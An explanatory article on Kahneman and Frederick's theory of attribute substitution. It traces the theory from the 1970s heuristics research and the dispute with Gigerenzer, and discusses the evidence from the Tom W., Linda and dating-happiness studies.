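# Kahneman and Frederick's theory of attribute substitution

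## Judgment heuristics before 2002

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman of Princeton and Shane Frederick of MIT proposed the theory of attribute substitution in a 2002 book chapter, *Representativeness Revisited*. According to the theory, a person who has to judge something hard to assess, such as how probable an event is, often judges something related that comes to mind more easily, such as how typical the event looks, and answers the original question with that judgment.

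Kahneman and Frederick were revising the heuristics and biases research that Kahneman had begun with Amos Tversky more than thirty years before. In that literature, a heuristic is roughly a mental shortcut to a judgment, and a bias is a systematic error that comes from relying on one. For most of those years, nobody working on heuristics defined the term much more precisely than that.

### A survey of people who knew statistics

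In 1969 Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 84 people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. Several of the respondents had written statistics textbooks. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971) reports their answers. One question described an experiment on 20 subjects that had confirmed the respondent's theory with a significant result (z = 2.23, where 1.96 is enough by the usual two-tailed test). Respondents estimated the probability that a further group of 10 subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result, this time by the more lenient one-tailed test. The median answer was .85. A reasonable answer is about .48, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between .40 and .60.

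The figure of .48 can be checked by first supposing that the true effect is exactly as large as the one observed in the first sample. The second group is half the size of the first, so the expected test statistic shrinks by a factor of √2, from 2.23 to about 1.58. The threshold for the one-tailed test is 1.645, which gives the second result a .473 chance of reaching significance. If every effect size is instead treated as equally likely beforehand, the chance is .478. A researcher who initially doubted the theory should estimate a lower chance.

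Another question concerned a doctoral student who had found a surprising effect in 40 animals (t = 2.70) and then repeated the study with 20 more, the number the typical respondent had recommended. The second result pointed the same way but was not significant (t = 1.24). The most popular advice, from 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. But that difference was well within what chance produces (t = .53), so it needed no explanation.

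Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect a random sample to resemble the population it comes from, however small the sample is. The law of large numbers guarantees this resemblance only for very large samples, but the respondents behaved as if it held for small ones too. The mathematical psychologists did no better than the general audience. Both groups were small and made up of volunteers, and Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that they represented the profession. The finding was awkward even so, because the mathematical psychologists, as Kahneman and Frederick later put it, "did know better." Most of them could have worked out the right answers on the back of an envelope, but they answered by some other method.

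### The three heuristics of 1974

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the *Science* article that made their research program famous, examined how people judge probabilities and quantities. It began with an analogy from vision. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This usually works because distant objects do look more blurred, but on a hazy day it makes objects seem farther away than they are. Tversky and Kahneman argued that these judgments go right and wrong in the same way, and they described three heuristics.

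People using the *representativeness* heuristic judge the probability that something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. For example, people told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail think he is likely to be a librarian because he fits the stereotype. The typical bias is neglect of base rates, the shares of the different categories in the population. Farmers far outnumber librarians, which should raise the probability that Steve is a farmer, but people neglect this because it doesn't affect how closely he resembles one. In one experiment, subjects read personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer"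 are the prior odds multiplied by the weight of the evidence in the sketch. Since both groups read the same sketches, their odds should have differed by a factor of (.7/.3)², or 5.44, but they gave nearly the same probabilities. Both groups even answered .5 for a sketch of a well-liked married man of 30 that was written to be uninformative, though subjects who saw no sketch used the stated proportions correctly.

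"Neglect" was somewhat too strong a word. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) acknowledged in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that the stated proportions had made a small but statistically significant difference in the original experiment, and that researchers had since found several ways to make it larger. They concluded that people generally underweight explicit base rates without ignoring them.

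People often judge how frequent or probable something is by its *availability*, the ease with which instances come to mind. Someone may assess the risk of a heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among acquaintances. This is sensible because common things are mostly easier to recall than rare ones, but fame, vividness and recency also make things easier to recall. Tversky and Kahneman described subjects who heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged which sex had more names on it. The subjects wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names.

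*Anchoring* takes a different form, in which people start from an initial value and adjust it, usually too little. High-school students with five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250. Others, who saw the same numbers in ascending order, gave a median of 512. The correct product is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. The starting value can also be unrelated to the question. In the best-known demonstration, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who got the number 10, and 45 percent among those who got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

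### A word without a definition

Tversky and Kahneman did not give a general definition of a heuristic in the article. In the opening paragraph they wrote of "heuristic principles" that reduce complex tasks to simpler operations, and in the next one of "heuristic rules." They called availability a "useful clue" to frequency in one place and a "procedure" for estimating it in another, although a procedure is what a person does with a clue. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) conceded that the article had variously treated heuristics as principles, processes and sources of cues. He thought that the vagueness "did no damage," because the program dealt with only three heuristics and had defined each well enough.

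In *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach*, a survey of the field, Keren and Teigen (2004) traced the term "heuristic" to the mathematician George Pólya and to research on problem solving. There it meant a rule of thumb that may fail, as opposed to an algorithm, which guarantees a correct result. A problem solver usually knows that he or she is using a rule of thumb and can decide not to. Keren and Teigen observed that it was "not at all clear" from the early work whether the same was true of a person judging by representativeness. The lack of a definition therefore left open whether people choose these shortcuts or simply find themselves with an answer.

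### The exchange with Gigerenzer

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich, thought the vagueness had done a great deal of damage. In 1991 he had complained that the heuristics were largely undefined and could be fitted to almost any result after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky answered that and other criticisms in a 1996 article. Gigerenzer replied in the same issue of *Psychological Review* with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), and both sides added postscripts.

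Part of the quarrel was about when psychologists may call an answer an error. Another part, which bears on attribute substitution, was Gigerenzer's charge that the heuristics "explain too little and too much." He argued that they explain too little because they don't specify when a given heuristic will operate or by what steps, and too much because one or another will fit any result. If people neglect base rates, the researcher can credit representativeness. If people give base rates too much weight, which also happens, the researcher can say that they anchored on the base rate and adjusted too little. Gigerenzer compared the one-word labels to Rorschach inkblots, and the explanations to Molière's joke about the doctor who says opium causes sleep because of its "dormative properties."

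Gigerenzer wanted models of the mental process that could turn out to be false. As an example, he gave his work with Ulrich Hoffrage. They had found that about three times as many answers agree with Bayes' rule when a problem gives its numbers as absolute frequencies instead of probabilities or percentages. They explained that the calculation takes fewer steps with frequencies. In his postscript, Gigerenzer wrote that a theory can fail by being wrong or by being indeterminate, and that being indeterminate may be worse because nobody can disprove or improve such a theory.

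Kahneman and Tversky had a good reply to the claim that the heuristics were untestable, at least for representativeness. They argued that researchers can measure representativeness and so don't need to define it in advance. One group of subjects ranks a set of occupations by how well a described person fits the stereotype of each. Another group ranks the same occupations by how probable it is that the person works in them. If people judge probability by resemblance, the two rankings should agree, and disagreement would count against the hypothesis. The rankings were nearly identical in several experiments, and Kahneman and Tversky complained that Gigerenzer had largely ignored this evidence. They added that studies of loudness or fairness also rely on what subjects take the word to mean, not on a theoretical model of loudness or fairness.

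Their answer to the other half of the charge was weaker. They admitted that they had no comprehensive account of how different tasks and wordings evoke different heuristics, though they had studied the question several times. In the postscript they defended the gap by writing that "Much good psychology would fail this criterion." They argued that the Gestalt rules of perception, such as the rule that people see similar items as belonging together, are valuable even though they do not determine how people will group the items in every display. This is a fair defense of studying heuristics at all, but it does not answer the base-rate example, in which a researcher who has two heuristics and no rule for choosing between them can explain either result. Gigerenzer's request for conditions was still unmet when the exchange ended. Tversky died in June 1996, shortly before the exchange appeared in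 print.

### Two systems

Explaining when a shortcut will govern a judgment requires some account of what else the person might have done. By the late 1990s many psychologists had such an account in dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a quick, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Kahneman took the names *System 1* and *System 2* from Stanovich and West's *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000). System 1 is fast, automatic, effortless, associative, and hard to control or change. System 2 is slow and effortful, works one step at a time, and can follow rules. Evans and Stanovich (2013) later preferred the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, with rapid Type 1 processes supplying a default answer that stands unless higher-order reasoning intervenes.

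In the lecture, Kahneman maintained that he and Tversky had held a two-system view from the start, before the terminology existed. Their early papers partly support this. In 1971 Kahneman and Tversky recommended explicit computation as the precaution against bad statistical intuitions, and in 1974 they wrote that experienced researchers fall into the same biases as everyone else "when they think intuitively." But they did not describe in those papers how the two kinds of thinking interact.

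In Kahneman and Frederick's account, System 1 produces impressions, and System 2 turns them into explicit judgments and is supposed to check them, but the checking is normally lax. Kahneman admitted that this way of talking is anthropomorphic. The two-system account changed how they interpreted the old analogy of judging distance on a hazy day. In 1974 the error seemed to follow directly from relying on blur as a cue. But people know when the day is hazy and could allow for it. System 1 produces the mistaken impression of distance, which becomes a mistaken judgment only if System 2 fails to correct it. The 84 researchers from 1969 likewise had the wrong intuition and failed to correct it, although they had the means to do so.

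### Where the theory appeared

Kahneman and Frederick's chapter appeared in 2002 in *Heuristics and Biases*, a collection of older and newer papers on the subject edited by Gilovich, Griffin and Kahneman. In the book, it comes directly after Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the Linda problem, their most disputed demonstration. The chapter gave the general definition of a heuristic that the 1974 article had lacked: a person uses a heuristic when they assess one attribute by substituting another that comes more readily to mind.

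Kahneman presented the theory again on December 8, 2002, in his Nobel lecture in Stockholm, when he received the prize in economics. The printed lecture was completed later, since it cites a personal communication from Frederick dated April 2003. Kahneman published two journal versions in 2003, with confusingly similar titles. *A perspective on judgment and choice* appeared in *American Psychologist* in September. *Maps of bounded rationality* appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December, with the same main title as the lecture but the subtitle "Psychology for behavioral economics." Kahneman and Frederick returned to the theory together in 2005 with "A Model of Heuristic Judgment," a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Thinking and Reasoning*.

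## The theory: how one attribute stands in for another

### The definition

Kahneman and Frederick define judgment by heuristic using two terms. The *target attribute* is the attribute of an object that a person means to judge, such as the probability of an event. The *heuristic attribute* is another property of the same object that, in the words Kahneman quoted from the chapter, "comes more readily to mind." A person judges by heuristic when they assess the target attribute by substituting the heuristic attribute for it. In the theory, the noun "heuristic" refers to the process of substitution, and the adjective refers to the attribute that a person substitutes on a particular occasion.

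Kahneman listed three ways the new model departs from the 1974 account. It explains representativeness and availability by the same process, whereas the old account treated them separately. It applies to any judgment, such as how large a picture is or how happy one's life is, and not only to judgments about uncertain events. It also explicitly addresses when people will correct an intuitive answer.

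### One judgment, step by step

Suppose a woman has to say what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. She has never seen a statistic on this, so the proportion, which is the target attribute, is hard for her to assess. But the question reminds her of couples she has known, and she notices how easily she can think of ones who split up quickly. In Kahneman's example, she may then answer as if the question had been whether swift breakups come readily to mind. To do so, she has to convert her sense of ease into a percentage. She might say 70 percent if several breakups came to mind at once, and 20 percent if she struggled to think of one. She gives that number unless something about it strikes her as wrong.

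Nadurak (2018), in *Two Types of Heuristics in Moral Decision Making*, reports the chapter's three conditions for substitution. The target attribute must be relatively inaccessible, an attribute related to it in meaning and association must be highly accessible, and System 2's critical operations must not reject the substitution. The woman would not need to substitute if she had read a survey on the subject that morning. She might reject her first answer if it occurred to her that people talk more about breakups than about couples who stay together.

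These conditions do not explain why she would think about ease of recall at all when the question was about a proportion. According to Nadurak, Carey Morewedge and Kahneman claimed in 2010 that judging a target attribute automatically evokes assessments of related attributes. On this view, the answer to an easier question comes to mind while the woman is considering the hard one, without her looking for it. The theory therefore addresses whether people choose these shortcuts or just find themselves with an answer, which Keren and Teigen thought the early work had left unclear.

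The theory predicts that anything that makes breakups easier to recall should raise the woman's estimate. It cannot predict the estimate itself, because the definition does not specify which percentage the mapping step assigns to each degree of ease.

### The old heuristics in the new terms

Representativeness fits the definition easily. The target attribute is probability and the heuristic attribute is similarity, so a person judges how likely Steve is to be a librarian by how much he resembles one. With availability, the target attribute is frequency or probability and the heuristic attribute is the ease with which instances come to mind. This fits slightly less well, because ease of recall is a fact about the person's memory and not really a property of the object being judged. In the lecture, Kahneman wrote of a "related" attribute instead of another property of the object, which describes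 availability better.

The definition also covers heuristics that nobody had named. Someone estimating the probability that one basketball team will beat another may map an impression of the teams' relative strength onto the probability scale. Kahneman said one could call this a "relative strength heuristic." He thought there was no finite list of heuristic attributes, but he considered simple liking or disliking especially important. It is the basis of what Paul Slovic and his colleagues call the affect heuristic.

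The theory, however, unifies the original three heuristics partly by leaving out anchoring, because substitution requires a second attribute and anchoring involves only one. When people see the number 65 on a wheel of fortune and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members are African countries, they are judging that percentage throughout. The wheel only makes high percentages come to mind more easily for a while. *A perspective on judgment and choice* explains that anchoring raises the accessibility of one value of the target attribute relative to other values of the same attribute.

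Some other shortcuts fall outside the definition too. Nadurak gives the case of a person who has a chance to lie, remembers the rule against lying, and refrains. This is quick and takes little effort, but it isn't substitution, because the person answers the original question of whether the act would be a lie. Nadurak adopts Anuj Shah and Daniel Oppenheimer's broader definition, under which any method that reduces the effort of a decision is a heuristic. Substitution is one of several such methods.

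### Two horses

The perceptual example in the 2003 articles is a photograph of two horses. The question is how large the horses are on the page. The two images are the same size, but observers see a compelling difference because they have an impression of the horses' size in three-dimensional space. Images of equal size can easily represent animals of different sizes at different distances. Size on the page is the target attribute, and three-dimensional size is the heuristic attribute.

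Kahneman notes that observers give lengths scaled to the page, rather than in feet as they might for a real horse, so they use the correct scale but judge the wrong attribute. Most people have no separate impression of size on the page to report, though painters and experienced photographers do better. Observers could get the correct answer with a ruler, but nothing prompts them to use one.

### What comes to mind

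The theory depends heavily on *accessibility*, which is how easily particular mental content comes to mind. Kahneman took the term from research on memory and social cognition but used it more broadly, as *A perspective on judgment and choice* acknowledges. In his usage, objects, their attributes, and particular values of those attributes can all be more or less accessible.

Kahneman illustrated accessibility with drawings of the same blocks in two arrangements. When the blocks form a tower, anyone can see roughly how tall it is, but not how much area the blocks would cover if they lay side by side. Working out the area takes a deliberate step, such as multiplying the area of one block by the number of blocks. When the blocks lie flat, the area is obvious but the height of the tower they could make is not, even though both drawings contain the same information. Accessibility is a matter of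 degree, and practice changes it. Kahneman expected that with enough practice a person could visualize the tower almost without effort, much as a chess master sees a chessboard differently from a novice.

What comes to mind depends mainly on the object itself, but also on other factors. If a large green letter appears next to a small blue one, people think of "green" first, unless they are told to look for the smaller letter. Kahneman compared saying that one team beat another with saying that the second team lost to the first. Both sentences report the same fact, but they bring different thoughts to mind because each draws attention to its grammatical subject. Mentioning a social category temporarily makes the traits in its stereotype more accessible. Strong emotion brings up related thoughts and crowds out others.

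Context can even keep people from noticing an alternative. People see an ambiguous character as a letter among letters and as a number among numbers, and those who see only one version do not notice the ambiguity. Kahneman argued that intuition suppresses uncertainty in the same way. This would help explain why people are so confident in substituted answers, since a person must have two incompatible thoughts about something to doubt either.

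Some attributes are almost always accessible because people register them automatically. Tversky and Kahneman had called these *natural assessments* in 1983. According to Kahneman, the 2002 chapter gave an admittedly incomplete list that included size, distance, loudness, similarity, surprisingness, mood, whether something is good or bad, and how readily one thing seems to cause another. For the assessment of good and bad, Kahneman cites an experiment that John Bargh reported in 1997. Participants moved a lever to clear each word from a screen as soon as it appeared, some by pulling the lever toward themselves and others by pushing it away. The meaning of the words was irrelevant to the task, but participants were relatively faster to pull for words like "love" and to push for words like "vomit." They began to respond before they had consciously registered the word's meaning.

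Natural assessments are the obvious candidates for heuristic attributes, since they are ready before anyone asks for them. Probability is not on the list.

Accessibility is itself a natural assessment, which has caused some confusion with availability. Every heuristic attribute, whether similarity, liking or size, has to be accessible, but in the availability heuristic the person also assesses accessibility itself. The woman with the question about relationships judges how accessible breakups are and uses that impression as her answer. Kahneman admitted in a footnote that he and Tversky caused the confusion by choosing the word "availability" in 1973.

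### Framing and risky choice

In the lecture and the 2003 articles, Kahneman also used accessibility, but not substitution, to explain the two other main topics of his work with Tversky. One was framing, in which people choose differently between the same options when the description changes. The other was prospect theory, their account of choices under risk.

The standard example of framing concerns a disease that will probably kill 600 people. Some respondents choose between a program that will save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A substantial majority choose the certain rescue. Other respondents choose between a program under which 400 people will die and one with a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Most of them choose the gamble, although the programs are the same as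 in the first version. Kahneman argues that people passively accept the description they are given, just as people who see blocks lying flat don't work out how tall a tower they would make. The first description emphasizes the certainty of saving people, which is attractive, and the second emphasizes the certainty of deaths, which is repellent.

This is close to substitution, because Kahneman thought that the immediate emotional response to the certain option helped drive the choice, and a feeling can serve as a heuristic attribute. But the two groups differ because the descriptions they read make different features of the outcomes accessible. This explanation would work even if respondents were evaluating exactly what they meant to evaluate.

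Prospect theory rests on the idea that changes are more accessible than levels. Water at 20°C feels warm to a hand that has been in much colder water and cool to one that has been in much warmer water. Kahneman and Tversky thought people react to money similarly, and Kahneman gave two problems to show it. Most people refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. But most people prefer an even chance of winning $50 or losing $200 to a certain loss of $100. The second problem is the first with final wealth $100 lower in every outcome, and hardly anyone thinks that having $100 less would be a reason to start gambling.

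The choices make sense if people evaluate gains and losses instead of final wealth, and if losses count for about twice as much as gains. If we simplify by treating value as otherwise proportional to money, the first gamble is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25, worse than the zero from refusing it. The second gamble is worth ½ × 50 − ½ × 2 × 200 = −175, better than the certain loss, which is worth −200.

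If the choice depends on accessibility, bringing total wealth to mind should change it. Kahneman described a version in which people first estimate their total wealth, W, and then choose between owning W and an even chance of owning W − $100 or W + $150. Most people refuse this gamble when it is presented as a chance to lose $100 or win $150, but they mildly prefer it in this version. The result is only suggestive. Kahneman called the experiments informal and said that nobody had systematically studied choices in this form.

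### Correcting an intuitive answer

Kahneman and Frederick attributed every intuitive error to both systems, as they did with misjudged distances on a hazy day. System 2 can intervene in two ways, which Kahneman illustrated with two problems. In one, graduate students in psychology read an unreliable personality sketch of Tom W., an orderly and unsociable student, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. A student could have made an *adjustment* by reasoning that Tom W. seems like a library science type but few people study library science, and moving that field down the ranking. In the other problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of political activism, and most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller." A person who noticed that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller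 should *replace* the intuitive answer, because it is wrong.

Kahneman thought adjustment was by far the more common of the two, but that it usually falls short. The intuitive impression comes first and acts as an anchor, and people adjust too little from anchors. Anchoring therefore still has a place in the theory, because it explains why corrections are incomplete.

The graduate students in these examples were well able to do the reasoning required, but very few of them did it. Kahneman's explanation is that people don't notice the substitution. The substitute is relevant to the question, and its value comes to mind quickly and with high confidence, so people have little reason to look for a statistical rule they already know. The bat-and-ball problem, a simple arithmetic puzzle that many university students get wrong, suggests that people often don't check their answers even when checking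 is easy.

In work that Kahneman describes, Richard Nisbett, David Krantz and their colleagues studied when such rules do come to mind by giving people formally identical problems about different subjects. People were most likely to reason statistically about games of chance, did so occasionally about sports, and rarely about the psychology of individuals. Stating explicitly how a sample had been drawn also made statistical reasoning more likely. Zukier and Pepitone found that people used base rates more when told to think like a statistician than when told to think like a psychologist, and Agnoli and Krantz found that brief training in the logic of sets improved answers to a simple version of the Linda problem. Nisbett's group called the rules "statistical heuristics," but they are deliberate System 2 rules and do not involve attribute substitution.

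Statistical training alone does not remove the intuitive answer. Kahneman pointed out that statistically knowledgeable students made the usual error when "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" were two items in a list of eight. When respondents compared only those two options, errors remained common among people without statistical training but became much rarer among people with it. Knowing the relevant statistical rule helped people when the problem reminded them of it.

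LeBoeuf and Shafir found a similar pattern in a study of framing. In a *between-subjects* design, where each person sees one version of a problem, people who enjoy thinking were just as susceptible to framing as anyone else. They were more consistent than others in a *within-subjects* design, where each person sees both versions. A thoughtful person who sees only one version has no second answer to compare with the first. Kahneman recommended between-subjects designs for studying intuition because seeing several versions gives people a cue to what the experimenter is varying.

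Time pressure, a second task and even a good mood make correction less likely. Financial incentives do not reliably make it more likely. Kahneman argued that high stakes make people try harder, but that they may put the extra effort into defending a decision they have already made.

### The charge of circularity

This account could easily become untestable. If the only evidence that an attribute was accessible is that people used it, the claim that people use accessible attributes cannot be wrong. The same problem arises with correction if psychologists infer whether the relevant rule came to mind solely from whether the bias disappeared.

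Kahneman answered the charge of circularity as it applies to correction. He held that people override an intuitive judgment when a rule they accept comes to mind early enough. This is not circular, he argued, because psychologists know a good deal about what makes such rules come to mind. They can use that knowledge to predict what will happen with a new problem, and the prediction can fail, even if they gained the knowledge by watching when people use the rules.

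The accessibility of attributes can be tested more directly. Kahneman expected people to take substantially longer to judge an inaccessible attribute, and to do worse at it while also holding several digits in memory. These tests offer a good answer to the charge of circularity, because a researcher can measure how accessible similarity and probability are for a given set of descriptions before checking whether anyone substitutes one for the other.

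The theory is less successful at answering Gigerenzer, who had wanted to know when a given heuristic would operate. Several attributes may be related to the target and highly accessible at once. A description of a person can evoke both similarity to a stereotype and liking, and measurements of speed may not show which will determine the answer. Kahneman conceded that there was no general theory of accessibility "and no prospect of one emerging soon." *A perspective on judgment and choice* also concedes that the theory makes no specific predictions about which heuristic people will use in a given situation. Researchers can use the theory to generate such predictions by considering what is likely to be accessible, and can test them by looking for the expected biases and by comparing judgments of the target and heuristic attributes.

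The theory makes some progress on base rates, which had been Gigerenzer's example. It implies that people will give base rates more weight when a problem contains stronger cues to their relevance. Kahneman reports that experiments support this, though people still gave base rates too little weight compared with information about the particular case. This is the kind of condition Gigerenzer had asked for. The theory has no comparable rule for which of two attributes people will use when both come to mind equally easily.

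## Do people answer a different question, and do they notice?

### Comparing the two attributes

Nobody can observe attribute substitution directly, so Kahneman and Frederick's main evidence comes from an indirect test they named the *heuristic elicitation design*. One group judges the target attribute and another judges the heuristic attribute. If people substitute the heuristic attribute for the target, the two groups' judgments should agree, even where sound reasoning would make them differ. Kahneman and Tversky had already used this comparison to defend representativeness against Gigerenzer.

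Similarity and probability should differ in the case of Tom W. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) describes three groups of subjects. In the first, 65 people estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. In the second, 69 people read a sketch of Tom W. and ranked the fields by how similar he was to the typical student in each. The third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in each. Only this group was told that a psychologist had written the sketch from projective tests while Tom W. was still in high school.

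The psychology students had little faith in such tests. Their median estimate was that predictions based on them would pick the right field 23 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for predictions based on what high-school seniors say about their own interests and plans. With evidence this weak, their probability rankings should have stayed close to the base rates. Tom W. resembles students in the less popular fields, so such rankings would have run roughly opposite to the similarity rankings. Kahneman gives the correlation between similarity and base rates as −.65, but judged probability had a correlation of .97 with similarity.

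The original report gives −.65 as the correlation between judged likelihood and base rates, not between representativeness and base rates. The correlation for the latter pair, calculated from the report's averages, is about −.61, so the discrepancy hardly matters. More than 95 percent of the psychology students thought Tom W. was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the estimated base rates favored humanities and education by about three to one.

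In a follow-up, subjects ranked the same nine fields for five boys, using short sketches that a counselor had supposedly written when the boys were in ninth grade. The correlations between likelihood and similarity ranged from .88 to .96. Those between likelihood and base rates ranged from −.35 to .62, depending on whether the field that fitted the sketch was popular. Some subjects read that students like them got 55 percent of these predictions right, and others read 27 percent. The lower figure made subjects less confident in their first choices (.56 against .70) but did not move their rankings closer to the base rates. Finally, subjects ranked the fields for Don, knowing only that he was a first-year graduate student, and these rankings correlated .74 with the base rates.

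The Linda study used the same design with eight statements about Linda's present life. The average rankings by similarity and by probability correlated .99. Of the people ranking by similarity, 85 percent put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", as did 89 percent of those ranking by probability. Linda does resemble a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller, so this order is sensible for similarity. It is wrong for probability, because two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. Kahneman thought that stronger support for substitution "could hardly be imagined."

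### What the averages leave open

These correlations are between averages, so they don't show how any one person thought. Suppose half the psychology students had judged Tom W. by similarity and the other half had ranked the fields at random. The random rankings would average about 5 for every field, which would pull all nine averages halfway toward 5 without changing their order. The correlation with similarity would still be close to perfect, even though half the students had made no substitution.

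In that case, however, the averages would have bunched together, and they did not. The average likelihood ranks ran from 2.5 to 8.0, almost as wide a range as the 2.1 to 8.2 for the average similarity ranks. Kahneman argues that widely spread averages show that the respondents largely agreed with each other. Most of the students must therefore have produced rankings fairly close to the similarity ranking.

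The design cannot show how the students arrived at their probability rankings. A student might have asked how strongly the sketch pointed toward each field, without comparing Tom W. to a typical student, and ended up with much the same list. Different students ranked the fields by similarity and by probability, so the two rankings can't be compared within one person. In the follow-up study, Kahneman and Tversky calculated a correlation with base rates for each person, and these averaged only .13 and .16 in the two groups. This shows that individuals made little use of base rates, but not what they used instead.

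### What respondents mean by "probable"

Substitution requires that a person means to judge one thing but judges another. A critic can accept these numbers and still deny that this happened. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, or what one would expect from the story so far. Someone who says that Linda is probably a feminist bank teller may mean that this fits what they have heard about her, and it does. The experimenter has also described her, which in ordinary conversation would imply that the description matters. On this reading, the two groups agree so closely because they took the two questions to mean nearly the same thing, and the respondents made no mistake because they judged what they meant to judge.

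Kahneman and Tversky (1982) accepted that an apparent error can come from a misunderstood question or a misinterpreted answer. In the lecture, Kahneman also accepted this possibility for one of the theory's own examples. Tversky and Koehler had asked people for the home team's chances in 20 basketball games and then for the relative strength of the teams, and the two sets of ratings correlated .99. Kahneman allowed that people could reasonably take a question about who will probably win as a question about who is stronger. But he thought it "highly unlikely" that educated people have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity, or that they cannot tell the size of a picture from the size of a horse. In his view, they understand the question but fail to notice that they are answering another one.

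This reply is not enough by itself, because the critic only has to claim that people took the word this way on this occasion. The older experiments provide a better reply. The subjects who ranked fields for Don were asked what was "likely," just as they had been for the five boys, and they followed the base rates, so they evidently understood that the number of students in a field was relevant. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, subjects gave probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100 and expected a bonus for coming close to the estimates of a panel of accurate experts. It is hard to see how they could have thought the experimenters wanted to know what was plausible.

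The objection is stronger against the Linda problem. Statistically trained people made far fewer errors when they compared only the two critical statements, which suggests that they already had the mathematical concept. But a critic could answer that the shorter comparison changed how they understood the word.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig raised a different problem of language, the ambiguity of "and." The phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" can refer to everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does in an invitation, and people who read it that way are not wrong to think that it covers more people than "bank tellers." The phrase "bank tellers who are also active feminists" cannot easily be read that way. Hertwig also argued that the effect disappears when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. Barbara Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tested these claims in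 2001, in an experiment that the two sides designed jointly to settle their disagreement.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated that experiment in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants. They found the conjunction effect for Linda but not for James, the subject of the other sketch, although the original experiment had led them to expect it for both. They found no support for the ambiguity explanation. The Linda result therefore held up well, but the effect may depend on the particular description.

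Two other explanations of the fallacy don't depend on how people interpret the words. One is that people report how strongly the description supports each statement. Linda's history makes it more likely than before that she is a feminist bank teller, and if anything less likely that she is a bank teller, so the conjunction can have more support even though it must be less probable. The elicitation design can't easily separate support from similarity, because both would put the statements in much the same order. This explanation would compete with the representativeness heuristic but not with attribute substitution, because a person who means to judge probability and judges support instead has still substituted one attribute for another.

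The other explanation, random error, would need some further reason why the errors favor the conjunction. If people's estimates are right on average but vary, they will sometimes judge the conjunction more probable than its part by chance. But if error affects both estimates equally, this should happen no more than half of the time, and 89 percent of respondents judged the conjunction more probable.

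It is less clear whether the Tom W. result replicates. *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions* (Chan and Feldman, 2024) describes a plan to repeat the studies in Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper, including the Tom W. study, with about 1,300 Americans. Chan and Feldman drafted it with simulated results before collecting any data, so it is not yet evidence for or against the original finding.

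### Happiness, dating and good causes

The elicitation design measures a heuristic attribute that is already in people's minds, but an experimenter can also put one there. Kahneman and Frederick cite a 1988 study by Strack, Martin and Schwarz in which college students answered a survey that included questions about how happy they were with their life in general and how many dates they had had in the last month. The correlation between the answers was negligible when the happiness question came first, but .66 when the dating question came first.

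According to Kahneman, the dating question automatically evokes a feeling about one's love life, which people still have when they reach the happiness question and use to answer it. He thought the true correlation between this feeling and reported happiness must be higher than .66, since both measurements contain error. A later study produced a similar effect with marital satisfaction.

This is useful evidence because the experimenters changed what was accessible and the judgments changed with it. The correlation is also across individuals rather than averages. But the rival explanation is at least as strong here as in the Linda problem. A student who has just reported on dates may think the next question is still partly about dating, or may reasonably give more weight to a part of life they were just asked about. There is no agreed way to calculate an answer to "How happy are you with your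 life in general?", so nobody can say which question order gives the better answer.

Related research has not held up well. The main assumption of a well-known 1983 article by Schwarz and Clore was that people judge their overall well-being by their current mood. According to the blog post *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm*, a major replication attempt failed to reproduce the article's key finding, and several other articles report that the assumption is hard to reconcile with the reliability and validity of life-satisfaction judgments. This work does not test the effect of asking about dates first, but it is a reason to want a large replication of the dating study before relying on the figure of .66.

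Feelings also serve as heuristic attributes in the affect heuristic, which Slovic and his colleagues have applied to judgments of the costs and benefits of technologies, the safe concentration of chemicals, and the economic prospects of industries. Kahneman called the affect heuristic probably the most important development in the study of heuristics in decades. He thought that he and Tversky had missed it partly because social psychologists in the early 1970s took emotional biases for granted, and purely cognitive ones were the novelty.

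Kahneman's own evidence came from a 1994 study with Ilana Ritov of 37 public causes. Respondents answered questions about how important each issue was, how much they would donate, whether they supported political action, and how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing. The causes ranked in very similar order on all four questions, which Kahneman took to mean that people had expressed the same feeling on four different scales. He and his colleagues interpreted jurors' awards of punitive damages in the same way, as outrage expressed in dollars.

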